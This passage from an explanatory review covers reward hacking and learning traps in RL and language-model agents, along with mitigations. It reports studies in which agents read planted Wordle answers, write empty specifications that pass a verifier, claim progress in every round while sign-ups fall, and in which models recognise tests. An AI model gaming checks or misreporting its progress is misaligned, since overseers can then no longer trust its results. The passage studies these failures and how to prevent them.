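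Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish that can also appear apart from the cheese, and keys and chests. They varied the share of revealing levels, which separate the goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10 per cent revealing levels to succeed in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, which suggests that no single share can be relied on across tasks. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent in the corner task.

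The best of these methods made new levels by changing existing ones and used a separate program to calculate the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. Usually, though, nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the method has to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. In the keys and chests task, the method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate made its poor results there look close to the best possible.

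If every training level has the cheese in the corner, an adversary that only replays past levels can't find one that exposes the problem. An adversary that edits levels can, provided its edits can move the cheese out of the corner. The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds, which designers are least likely to have checked.

Minimax training can also stall when some regret is unavoidable, for instance because the agent can't see where the cheese is. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adversary may then keep choosing levels where the agent can't improve, so the agent stops learning on levels where it still could improve. The paper proposes a method that lets the agent keep learning.

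Armstrong and colleagues use another method in CoinRun. Their agent looks at unlabelled pictures from 50 of the new levels and forms two hypotheses about the reward, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person chooses between two pictures that represent the hypotheses, and the agent trains further on the chosen hypothesis. It then collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent and 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued both hypotheses without a person's help. The method belongs to the company where some of the researchers worked, and they don't publish the algorithm, so the result is hard for others to check. The method also requires access to the new conditions before the agent has to perform in them.

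A test is informative only if it separates the goal from its proxies, whatever the training method. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes describing the intended behaviour through many different proxies and holding some out for testing. In CoinRun, this could mean training with coins at the end of the level and on high platforms, then testing with coins behind the starting point.

### Is it really a goal?

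"Goal" may be too strong a word for a policy that has only learned to run right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. In a maze without cheese, every path serves the goal of finding cheese equally well, so aimless wandering looks the same as pursuit. It is similarly hard to say what goal the CoinRun agent has, because its policy and its critic point to different ones.

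The usual reply is that describing an agent by a goal is justified if it predicts what the agent will do. Brown and Young's results support this. They gave each object a score based on an agent's choices between some pairs, then used the scores to predict which object it would reach more often in other pairs. Their predictions were right in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even though training had never required the agents to rank the objects consistently. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that when such descriptions are useful, this is good evidence that a system really is an agent with intentions, but we can predict where an agent will get stuck without settling whether it has intentions.

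Saying that an agent has a goal is justified only if it predicts the agent's behaviour better than a simpler description does. Langosco and colleagues built this comparison into their formal definition by asking whether a path is more probable for an agent heading to some goal or for a device that follows a simple rule. They tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid on paths they had scripted themselves. A path to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7 per cent for a path that mostly wandered at random.

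The devices in this test react only to the kind of cell in front of them. A quarter of all such rules move the device right when the next cell is empty, while only a few of the 400 or so possible goals predict a straight path to the right equally well. By this measure, a policy that only runs right across an empty grid would count as a device, in line with the objection. The CoinRun agent also dodges monsters, but the crude program that moves right collected nearly as many coins.

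The evidence that the agent has a goal is stronger in the cheese task. Each maze has only one route between any two places, and the route to the top right corner often leads away from it for a while. A policy that always moved up or right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen, so "go to the top right corner" predicts its path where a simple rule about direction fails.

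Such tests are easier in mazes than in most other settings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can see everything relevant, design the environments, and assume that the agent pursues its goal perfectly in all of them. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

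## Do language-model agents get trapped in the same ways?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task and a transcript of what has happened so far, writes its next action, and receives the result. Its policy assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Such an agent can retry a failing command or polish the same web page for hours, much as the wheeled robot turned left and right on the spot.

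This repetition can have two sources. Training may have fixed a habit in the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so that it recurs in run after run. Or the repetition may arise within one run, with no change to the weights, because the model bases each output on a transcript that already contains its earlier ones. Restarting the agent with an empty transcript helps distinguish the two, because a trained habit returns immediately, while repetition that depends on the transcript returns only if it starts again by chance.

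### How training narrows behaviour

Developers often train language models with a policy-gradient method called GRPO, which runs the model several times on the same task and compares the results. A run with reward R gets the score

A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

and training makes the text of high-scoring runs more likely. If 8 of 16 runs earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful runs score +1 and the others −1. If all 16 runs earn the same, R minus the average is zero for every run, and the reward teaches the model nothing.

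This kind of training mostly reinforces what a model already does, as it did with the agent that kept choosing the second-best of three actions. If two lines of reasoning solve a task equally well, nothing in the reward preserves both, and whichever happens to come up more often can displace the other. This does no harm until the surviving line of reasoning stops working. Then all the runs tend to fail alike, so there are no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

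*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of narrowing in models trained on tasks that take several turns: a betting game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake and a simulated online shop. The models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three tasks and 3 billion for the shop. In the betting game and Sokoban, performance improved early and then collapsed. Early in training, the model reasoned about the bets in varied ways, but later it repeated fixed phrases. The paper calls this an "echo trap". It did not appear in the shop, probably because the model was already fairly good at shopping before training.

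They looked for warning signs in the training records:

| Task | Rewards stop varying between runs | Average reward | Size of updates spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Betting game | About step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | About step 10 | Collapses at about step 10 | Step 110 |

The model seldom recovered after the updates spiked. The drop in variation in reward gave 50 steps' warning in Frozen Lake but none in Sokoban. The drop is also ambiguous, because a model that has mastered a task earns the same reward every time too. Performance in Frozen Lake was close to its best when the variation disappeared.

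The echo trap is a learning failure and not a Goodhart effect, because the reward itself fell.

### Varied text that ignores the question

Researchers often monitor training through *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Wang and colleagues expected entropy to decline steadily in healthy training and treated erratic changes as a warning. In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that entropy can stay high while the reasoning stops depending on the task, a failure they call template collapse.

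Write X for the task the model sees and Z for its reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning then splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The usual entropy measures track H(Z | X), which is how much the reasoning varies for the same task. The *mutual information*, I(X; Z), is how much can be learned from the reasoning about which task it was for. Suppose a model sees four puzzles equally often and has four equally likely ways of reasoning about each. If all 16 texts are different, H(Z | X) and the mutual information are both 2 bits. If the model uses the same four texts for every puzzle, H(Z | X) is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero.

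To estimate mutual information, the researchers take each piece of reasoning and check which task in the batch would make the model most likely to write it. With 64 tasks and complete template collapse, this method picks the right task only 1.56 per cent of the time. In their runs, the measure fell well before performance did. The best version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained.

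*RAGEN-2* attributes the collapse to the relative strength of two parts of each update. One part comes from differences in reward between runs on the same task. The other comes from standard terms that keep the model close to its original version and its output varied, regardless of the task. When the rewards hardly differ, the second part dominates and gradually makes the model's reasoning more alike across tasks.

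The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which researchers sorted tasks into four groups by how much the rewards varied, then trained a separate model on each. Performance and mutual information both declined steadily from the group with the most variation to the group with the least. Dropping low-variation tasks during training also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent in Frozen Lake. It made almost no difference on two arithmetic tasks, where the model already succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The benefit also disappeared in Frozen Lake when the ice was so slippery that differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

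In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a similar filter delayed collapse in Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140 when it kept 75 per cent of the tasks, and prevented collapse when it kept half. Both studies trained models far smaller than the current leading ones, so the results show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence of how often large developers run into it.

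### When an empty answer beats a serious attempt

A model can also settle on a useless answer that passes a check. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write *specifications*, precise statements of what a program does, in the programming language Dafny. Dafny's verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but it doesn't check whether the specification is useful. A specification that guarantees nothing is true of every program, so it passes.

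Huang and colleagues therefore also test each specification against wrong results that the program could never produce, such as 100 as the largest number in a list of single digits. A good specification rules these out. The reward has four parts:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier accepts it | 0.30 |
| The specification rules out wrong results | Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share ruled out |

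An empty specification passes the first three stages and earns 0.50. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. Suppose a serious attempt passes verification with probability p and, when it passes, rules out three quarters of the wrong results, for a total reward of 0.875. Its average reward is then 0.2 + 0.675p, which is more than 0.50 only if p is above about 44 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed verification in 1.7 per cent of attempts on the main test set, and a model at that level earns much more by writing empty specifications.

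Trott and colleagues' agents stayed in a dead end close to the goal for the same reason. A complete specification still earns the full reward of 1, so settling for an empty one is a learning failure. If verification were the last step rewarded, an empty specification would earn as much as a complete one, and the reward itself would be at fault.

Huang and colleagues give empty specifications a reward of zero, which keeps models from settling on them. A specification that rules out almost nothing would presumably still earn about 0.50, but the model can now improve it gradually by ruling out one more wrong result at a time. The concern about empty specifications is well reasoned, but the ablation study, which removes parts of the reward to see what each contributes, leaves this penalty in place. It therefore doesn't measure how often models would settle on empty specifications without the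 penalty.

Without the verification stage, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ruled out 29.4 per cent of the wrong results instead of 22.2 per cent, but it passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. It had learned to write strict specifications that its programs could not be proved to meet.

### Repetition within one run

No training takes place during an ordinary run, but the growing transcript can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent plays ten games in a row and has a 5 per cent chance of using a forbidden shortcut in each game until it first does so, and a 90 per cent chance in each game after that. It would use the shortcut at least once in about 40 per cent of such runs, and in 22 per cent of games on average. A tester who started every game with an empty transcript would find a rate of 5 per cent.

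*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of persistence. Agents played text-based games with access to a small set of files containing planted shortcuts, and a program automatically recorded each time an agent used one. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and kept their memory between games. One of the files contained the answer. Three models, gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro, each played 20 of these ten-game runs. Two others, qwen3.6-plus and kimi-k2.5, never used the shortcut in this setting.

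The agents often played several games before their first exploit. Roth and colleagues write that after it, a model "almost certainly hacks again", at a rate they describe as substantially higher than the overall one. The experiment doesn't support their calling hacking "addictive", because an agent that has opened the file has learned where the answers are, and that knowledge alone makes the next exploit easier. One could separate knowledge from habit by comparing these runs with others in which the file is mentioned in the transcript but the agent hasn't yet used it.

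Their other experiments tested what makes a first exploit more likely. Most models used shortcuts more often as the games became harder, for instance when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly banning shortcuts reduced their use but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace the agent if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models used shortcuts less often when threatened.

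Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model had five runs at each game and played it three times per run. Models used a given type of shortcut in 17.2 per cent of runs, averaged over four types, with a range from 8.5 per cent for gpt-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for grok-4.1-fast. How often a model used one type poorly predicted how often it used the others. For example, gpt-5.4 never read the planted solutions but exploited faults in the games' code in 28 per cent of runs.

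An agent that wins by reading the answer is gaming the specification rather than getting stuck in a loop. It still resembles a trapped agent, because many transcripts lead to a first exploit and few then return to solving the task as intended.

### Agents that take stagnation for progress

A long-running agent can also keep working without achieving anything. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to improve a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not see calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site, including page size and the number of steps to register.

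Each run had six rounds, and in each round the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each:

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered sign-ups | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
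| The simulator's count | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The sites started at about 33 sign-ups, and the last two columns are averages over three runs. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 per cent of its changes did not raise sign-ups. In one run that relied on the agent's own verdict, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an extra form, and sign-ups fell to 91, but all six changes were recorded as progress.

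The stronger model made mistakes in both directions, since it also rejected three of eight real improvements. On that task, it had to guess how visitors would react. It made no mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements that anyone could check in the files.

The study is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It used one agent model, and the stronger model's 44 per cent error rate comes from four of nine accepted changes. The 56 per cent figure depends on how the simulator weighs the four features, and a simulator that rewarded customer praise would have given a lower one. The third evaluator has a perfect record by construction, because it accepted only changes that raised the count. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a false success after drafting their plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition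 no evaluator made an error. They disclose this, and the new definition is reasonable because accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one. But the experiment therefore mostly shows agents making their results worse rather than failing to improve them.

Only the case that prompted the study shows literal stagnation. An agent ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and judged its own work by whether it had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agent noted the lack of progress, but that note counted as a new analysis. This is a single deployment without a comparison, though new analyses played the same role in it as the targets did in CoastRunners.

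The study supports a modest conclusion: an agent's statement that it has made progress carries little information when it cannot see the result.

### What current models do

Tests that offer no honest way to succeed still produce high rates of specification gaming. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for tasks that were impossible to complete as stated:

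| Test | Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to exploit the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better in every comparison. The instruction reduced the rate in three cases but not in the fourth. The summary also mentions an unproductive loop, in which a model retried failed actions hundreds of times, but gives no rate for it.

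Rates in everyday use are far lower. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. The two sets of figures are compatible because most everyday tasks have an honest solution. They also count different things, since a completion is a single output and a long run may contain hundreds. At 0.01 per cent per completion, up to 1 per cent of runs with 100 completions could contain such an action.

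Independent evaluators report a weakness closer to the one in the sign-up experiment. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on *verifiable* tasks, where someone can check the result. Progress on these tasks doesn't show how well a model chooses a measure of success when nobody has supplied one.

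Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded, and warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 showed signs of treating the situation as a test and making a choice partly because of it, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can say whether the measured rates are too low, or by how much.

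### How far the comparison with grid worlds goes

Language-model agents resemble maze agents most closely during training. A model that writes empty specifications is like an agent that stops in the dead end behind a wall, and an echo trap resembles a policy that commits too early to one action. In these cases, the model's weights serve the same function as the maze agent's values or action probabilities.

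Within a single run, Dash's functional graphs no longer apply directly, because a language model usually chooses its next words at random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of abandoning a failing approach at each attempt will eventually do so, after 100 attempts on average. But if its budget runs out after 50 attempts, it will still be stuck in about 60 per cent of runs.

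The state also differs because it includes the whole transcript, which grows with every action. An agent that sends the same failing command twice is therefore in a different state each time. To find loops, one has to check the things the agent is supposed to change, such as the files or the number of sign-ups, rather than the transcript. The growing transcript can help, since a record of 20 failures is a good reason to try something else, but it can also hurt, because it gives the model 20 examples of the same command to continue.

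Language-model agents have basins in a weaker sense. Each transcript has some probability of leading to the goal within the budget, rather than belonging to either the goal or a trap. A tester can estimate this probability by copying a run at the point where it seems stuck and continuing it many times, much as Nasir and Zenati started new runs from crowded places. If 20 continuations all fail, the chance of success from that point is probably below 14 per cent.

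The goal is the hardest part of the maze setting to apply to language-model agents. In a grid maze, the goal is a cell, and anyone can see whether the agent is in it. A language-model agent often gets its goal in words, such as "improve the website", and somebody has to decide what would count as reaching it. If the agent decides, it can stop short, declare success and end the run, and a search for endless loops would miss this. The cause is also harder to trace. The tests for a trapped maze agent compare returns under the reward it was trained on, but users of a language model seldom know its training reward, and the instructions they type have no reward attached.

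## What prevents a trap, or gets an agent out of one?

The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, stopping training early can save a boat that has only begun to circle, but it doesn't help an agent that has never found the goal. If the reward is flawed, the designer can limit how far the agent optimises it, hold the agent to behaviour that already works, or correct the reward. If the reward is right but learning fails, the agent has to try different things.

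### Stopping before the true return can fall

Karwowski and colleagues use their geometric account of training to derive a rule for when to stop. The designer doesn't know the true reward but assumes that the angle between it and the proxy is at most a chosen value, θ.

At each stage, training moves the policy's occupancy measure in some direction. Let φ be the angle between that direction and the proxy's own. A true reward that lies within θ of the proxy can be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of travel, and once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true return may be falling. The rule therefore stops training as soon as

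(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance).

In the example where the boat's proxy score gives 2 points for racing, 3 for circling and 0 for drifting, the score and the true reward are 79 degrees apart. The policy first moves straight in the proxy's direction, so φ is 0 and training continues. Once the boat no longer drifts, the path turns along the edge of the triangle and φ jumps to 71 degrees. The rule stops training there, with the boat racing 40 per cent of the time, the most it would have raced at any point in training.

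The same caution prevents a better result when racing earns 4 points. The angle is then 46 degrees, φ jumps to 76 degrees at the edge, and the rule stops training when the boat races 57 per cent of the time, although further training would have led it to race all the time. The rule stops there because it guards against a fall in any reward within 46 degrees of the score, and further training would have lowered some other reward in that range.

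Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the small random environments where 19.3 per cent of data points had shown a drop in true return. It prevented every drop, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

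The guarantee depends on how good the estimate of θ is. If the designer of the first boat had believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, training would have continued until the boat did nothing but circle. Estimating θ requires an independent way to judge the true reward, such as an expert who scores a sample of behaviour. If a proxy misleads the agent from the first step, there is no good moment to stop.

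Developers of language models can use a cruder version that needs no angle. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a program that tracks a model's score on an outside evaluation, ends training after k falls in a row and keeps the best saved version. The choice of k matters because scores fluctuate. If they varied purely at random, three evaluations in a row would include two straight falls one time in six, and four would include three straight falls one time in 24. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead describes ending training when a detector finds signs of reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the answers this produced from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be better than those produced with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

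### Staying close to behaviour that already works

A designer who chooses average speed as a proxy for good traffic is probably picturing ordinary drivers, for whom the two are correlated. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

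This definition is much narrower than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. It also suggests penalizing unfamiliar behaviour as a remedy. Human drivers hardly ever park on the ramp, so such a penalty should have kept the cars from stopping there.

To measure unfamiliarity, Laidlaw and colleagues use the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) between the occupancy measures of the two policies. One takes everything the new policy does, averages how many times more often it does each thing than the base policy, and subtracts 1. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

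gain in true return ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose the boat's base policy is to race 90 per cent of the time, drift 9 per cent and circle 1 per cent, and the score is again 2 for racing and 3 for circling. Over this behaviour, the score looks like a good proxy for the goal, with a correlation of 0.87.

| New policy | χ² | Gain in score | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
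|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Always circle | 99 | 2.00 | 4.85 | −3.26 | −3.00 |

Always circling still earns the higher score, but the penalty more than cancels the advantage because the boat circles 100 times as often as before. A boat that maximises its score minus the penalty races about 98 per cent of the time. The more common KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so for the always-circling boat it would be 4.6 instead of 99.

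Developers of language models usually apply a penalty to action probabilities, not to occupancy. The two are equivalent when a model gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly over a long run. A car with a 1 per cent chance of leaving its lane at each step is still in the lane after 100 steps in 37 per cent of runs. Raising that chance to 5 per cent barely changes the car's action probabilities at any one step, but it reduces the share of runs in which the car stays in its lane to 0.6 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs.

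They compared the penalties in four environments, three of which come from the study by Pan and colleagues. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes in a grid world and can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. The figures are median true returns over five random seeds, and higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | χ² penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
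|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevents the disaster in the third column. Only the occupancy penalty clearly improves on the base policy for blood glucose, where giving slightly less insulin at each step adds up to dangerous glucose levels. In the epidemic task, even the occupancy penalty recovers little of what training on the true reward would achieve. In the traffic task, a penalty that counted only states, not actions, did worse than the penalty on action probabilities.

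These results use the best penalty strength for each method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a designer who can't see the true reward couldn't have used it to choose that strength. They also found that agents trained with the occupancy penalty still visited some states that the base policy never reached. Nobody can compute the divergence exactly in a large environment, so a second neural network estimates it, and that network hadn't been trained enough. Training it more reduced the visits.

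Liu and colleagues then train the agent for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For the always-racing boat, their formula guarantees a true gain of 0.18, compared with 0.15 above. Across five environments, their policies did better than the earlier ones under these worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true reward. However, they also had to pick a value for r, and they say there is no principled way to choose it.

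Both methods need a base policy worth staying close to. If the base policy never takes the corridor to the goal, the penalty for taking it is infinite, so the agent stays wherever the base policy ends up.

### Repairing the reward

People can also use a trusted reference policy to find out what is wrong with a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They train an agent on the current reward, show a judge pairs of runs, one from the agent and one from the reference policy, and ask which is better. They then fit the correction to the answers, retrain the agent and repeat.

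When a judge prefers a racing boat to a circling one, the correction could either raise the reward for racing or lower it for circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues push the correction towards lowering the reward of the worse run because, they argue, designers mostly go wrong by rewarding something too generously. Where the proxy already agrees with the judge, they push the correction towards zero. Without these two rules, the repaired reward became too high for mediocre actions that the reference policy took, and performance was less stable.

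The method matched or beat every alternative on the same four tasks (traffic, epidemic, blood glucose and tomatoes) within the allowed number of comparisons. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and using the proxy with an occupancy penalty. The method worked even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. A bad reference policy would ruin an occupancy penalty, but here it only has to provide a useful contrast.

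The experiments used only three seeds, and a program judged the runs by their true reward, with some random errors. Judging would be much harder for a human, since a blood-glucose run lasts 5,760 steps. In that task, training on the repaired reward for longer than usual eventually made the results worse, so the repaired reward was still a proxy that an agent could safely optimise only up to a point.

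### Penalising exploits the designer knows about

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small room where one can account for every unit of reward. The room has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the true objective is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

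An agent trained on the sensor's count finished with a score of 23 and delivered nothing. A second agent, trained with an added penalty of 2 points each time it covered dirt or ended a run still carrying some, finished with the same score but delivered two of four units.

The penalty rests on an identity. Count each covering, and each unit still in the robot's hands at the end, as a cost of 1. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds 1 to the proxy, and it has either reached the bin or incurred a cost. Over a whole run, therefore,

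rise in proxy = units delivered + cost.

If the designer ends a run before the cost can exceed K, the robot will deliver at least the rise in the proxy minus K. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a limit.

The identity also shows that the method assumes the designer can measure the full cost. Subtracting that cost from the proxy gives the true objective, so the penalty in effect gives the agent information the sensor missed. This works in a room with two known exploits. If there were a third, such as pushing dirt into a corner outside the sensor's view, the cost would not include it and the identity would fail.

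The comparison between the agents isn't fair either. The first trained for 500 runs and the second for 800. Osei describes 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning only for the second agent, and they made up half of every batch of its training data. In an earlier version, the agent's own experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and its deliveries fell back towards the first agent's. The demonstrations may therefore account for much of the improvement. The penalty still has a purpose, because the sensor's count gives no extra reward for carrying dirt to the bin once the robot has picked it up.

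Some of Osei's figures are not quite consistent. The room starts with 20 cells that look clean, so a score of 23 means three units of dirt have disappeared from view, but Osei lists only two for the first agent. Osei also reports a cost of 1 for the second agent, which means it ended the run still holding dirt, but writes that it abandoned none. Each result comes from one final run in one layout.

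### Distrusting rewards that people disagree about

If the designer can't list the exploits, disagreement may point to them. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five value estimates side by side and collects reward ratings from three simulated annotators. The agent then chooses actions by the score

average value / (1 + σ_values + σ_ratings),

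where each σ is a standard deviation that measures disagreement. (The formula has adjustable weights, which come to 1 at Singha's main settings.) An action worth 4 on average counts for only 2 if the annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the value estimates agree.

In the test grids, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, entering a trap cell gives 4 every time, and each step subtracts 0.1. With γ at 0.95, re-entering a trap every other step yields a discounted return of about 39 after step penalties. This is a specification failure, because an ordinary agent gets more reward by staying at the trap than by reaching the goal.

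| Grid | Trap cells | Trap visits, ordinary agent | Trap visits, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 1 | 16.2 | About 0 |
| 8 by 8 | 2 | 111 | 14 |
| 10 by 10 | 3 | 141 | 10 |

The rows seem to cover different periods, since 16 visits fit into one run of 40 steps but 111 can't fit into one run of 60. In a separate, clearer comparison on the largest grid, visits fell from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 runs.

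An agent can avoid the trap and still not reach the goal. On the smallest grid, the agent's true return settled at −4.0, exactly what an agent gets for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap. Going straight to the goal would have earned about 9. Singha also reports an observed return of 9.1 for the same agent, which is consistent with reaching the goal. The paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers. If the true return is correct, the method stopped the agent from circling, but the agent wandered instead of reaching the goal.

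The formula may contribute to this. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so disagreement raises a bad action's score. Singha proves that disagreement lowers the score only for positive values, and an agent that is penalized for every step and hasn't found the goal will have many negative ones.

The simulated annotators also made the problem easier, because one of them was designed to give much noisier ratings in trap cells than elsewhere, so disagreement marked the traps. Real annotators could easily agree about a bad reward, as the people who approved of the claw in front of the camera did. The result without annotators is better evidence for the method: discounting by the value estimates alone still cut trap visits on the smallest grid from 16.2 to 4.

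### Learning from the goals an agent reached by accident

None of these methods helps an agent that has the right reward but never finds it. Hindsight relabelling did not reliably lead agents to the goal in the mazes of Trott and colleagues, but it has done much better elsewhere. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for agents that take a goal as part of their input. Suppose the agent in the eight-cell corridor is given cell 8 as its goal and ends up in cell 3. The method stores the run twice, once as a failure to reach cell 8 and once as a success at reaching cell 3. Both records are accurate because the moves have the same effects whichever goal the agent was given.

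A simple test of relabelling uses a row of switches, each on or off. The agent flips one switch at a time and has to match a target pattern, with a reward of −1 for every step until it does. With 40 switches there are more than a trillion patterns, so an agent that acts at random will almost never reach the right one. A standard learning method solved the task only up to 13 switches, and adding relabelling raised that to 50.

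Relabelling doesn't change the reward for the real goal, so it can't create the kind of dead end that a distance reward does. In the robot-arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, it even worked better with the plain success-or-failure reward than with a shaped one. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two requirements for relabelling: the reward for each goal must be all or nothing, and one must be able to tell from a state which goal it achieves. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the agent also still has to wander near the real goal by chance. This limit explains the trouble in the mazes.

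Recent work extends the idea to agents that follow instructions in words. When robots that act on camera images and instructions fail at a task they can't yet do, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains them on whatever tasks they happened to accomplish instead. For language-model agents, *AgentHER* (2026) notes that this requires working out what a long series of tool calls achieved, then writing an instruction that the run would have satisfied. A mistake in either step would teach the agent that it had succeeded at something it never did.

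### Going back, seeking novelty and following examples

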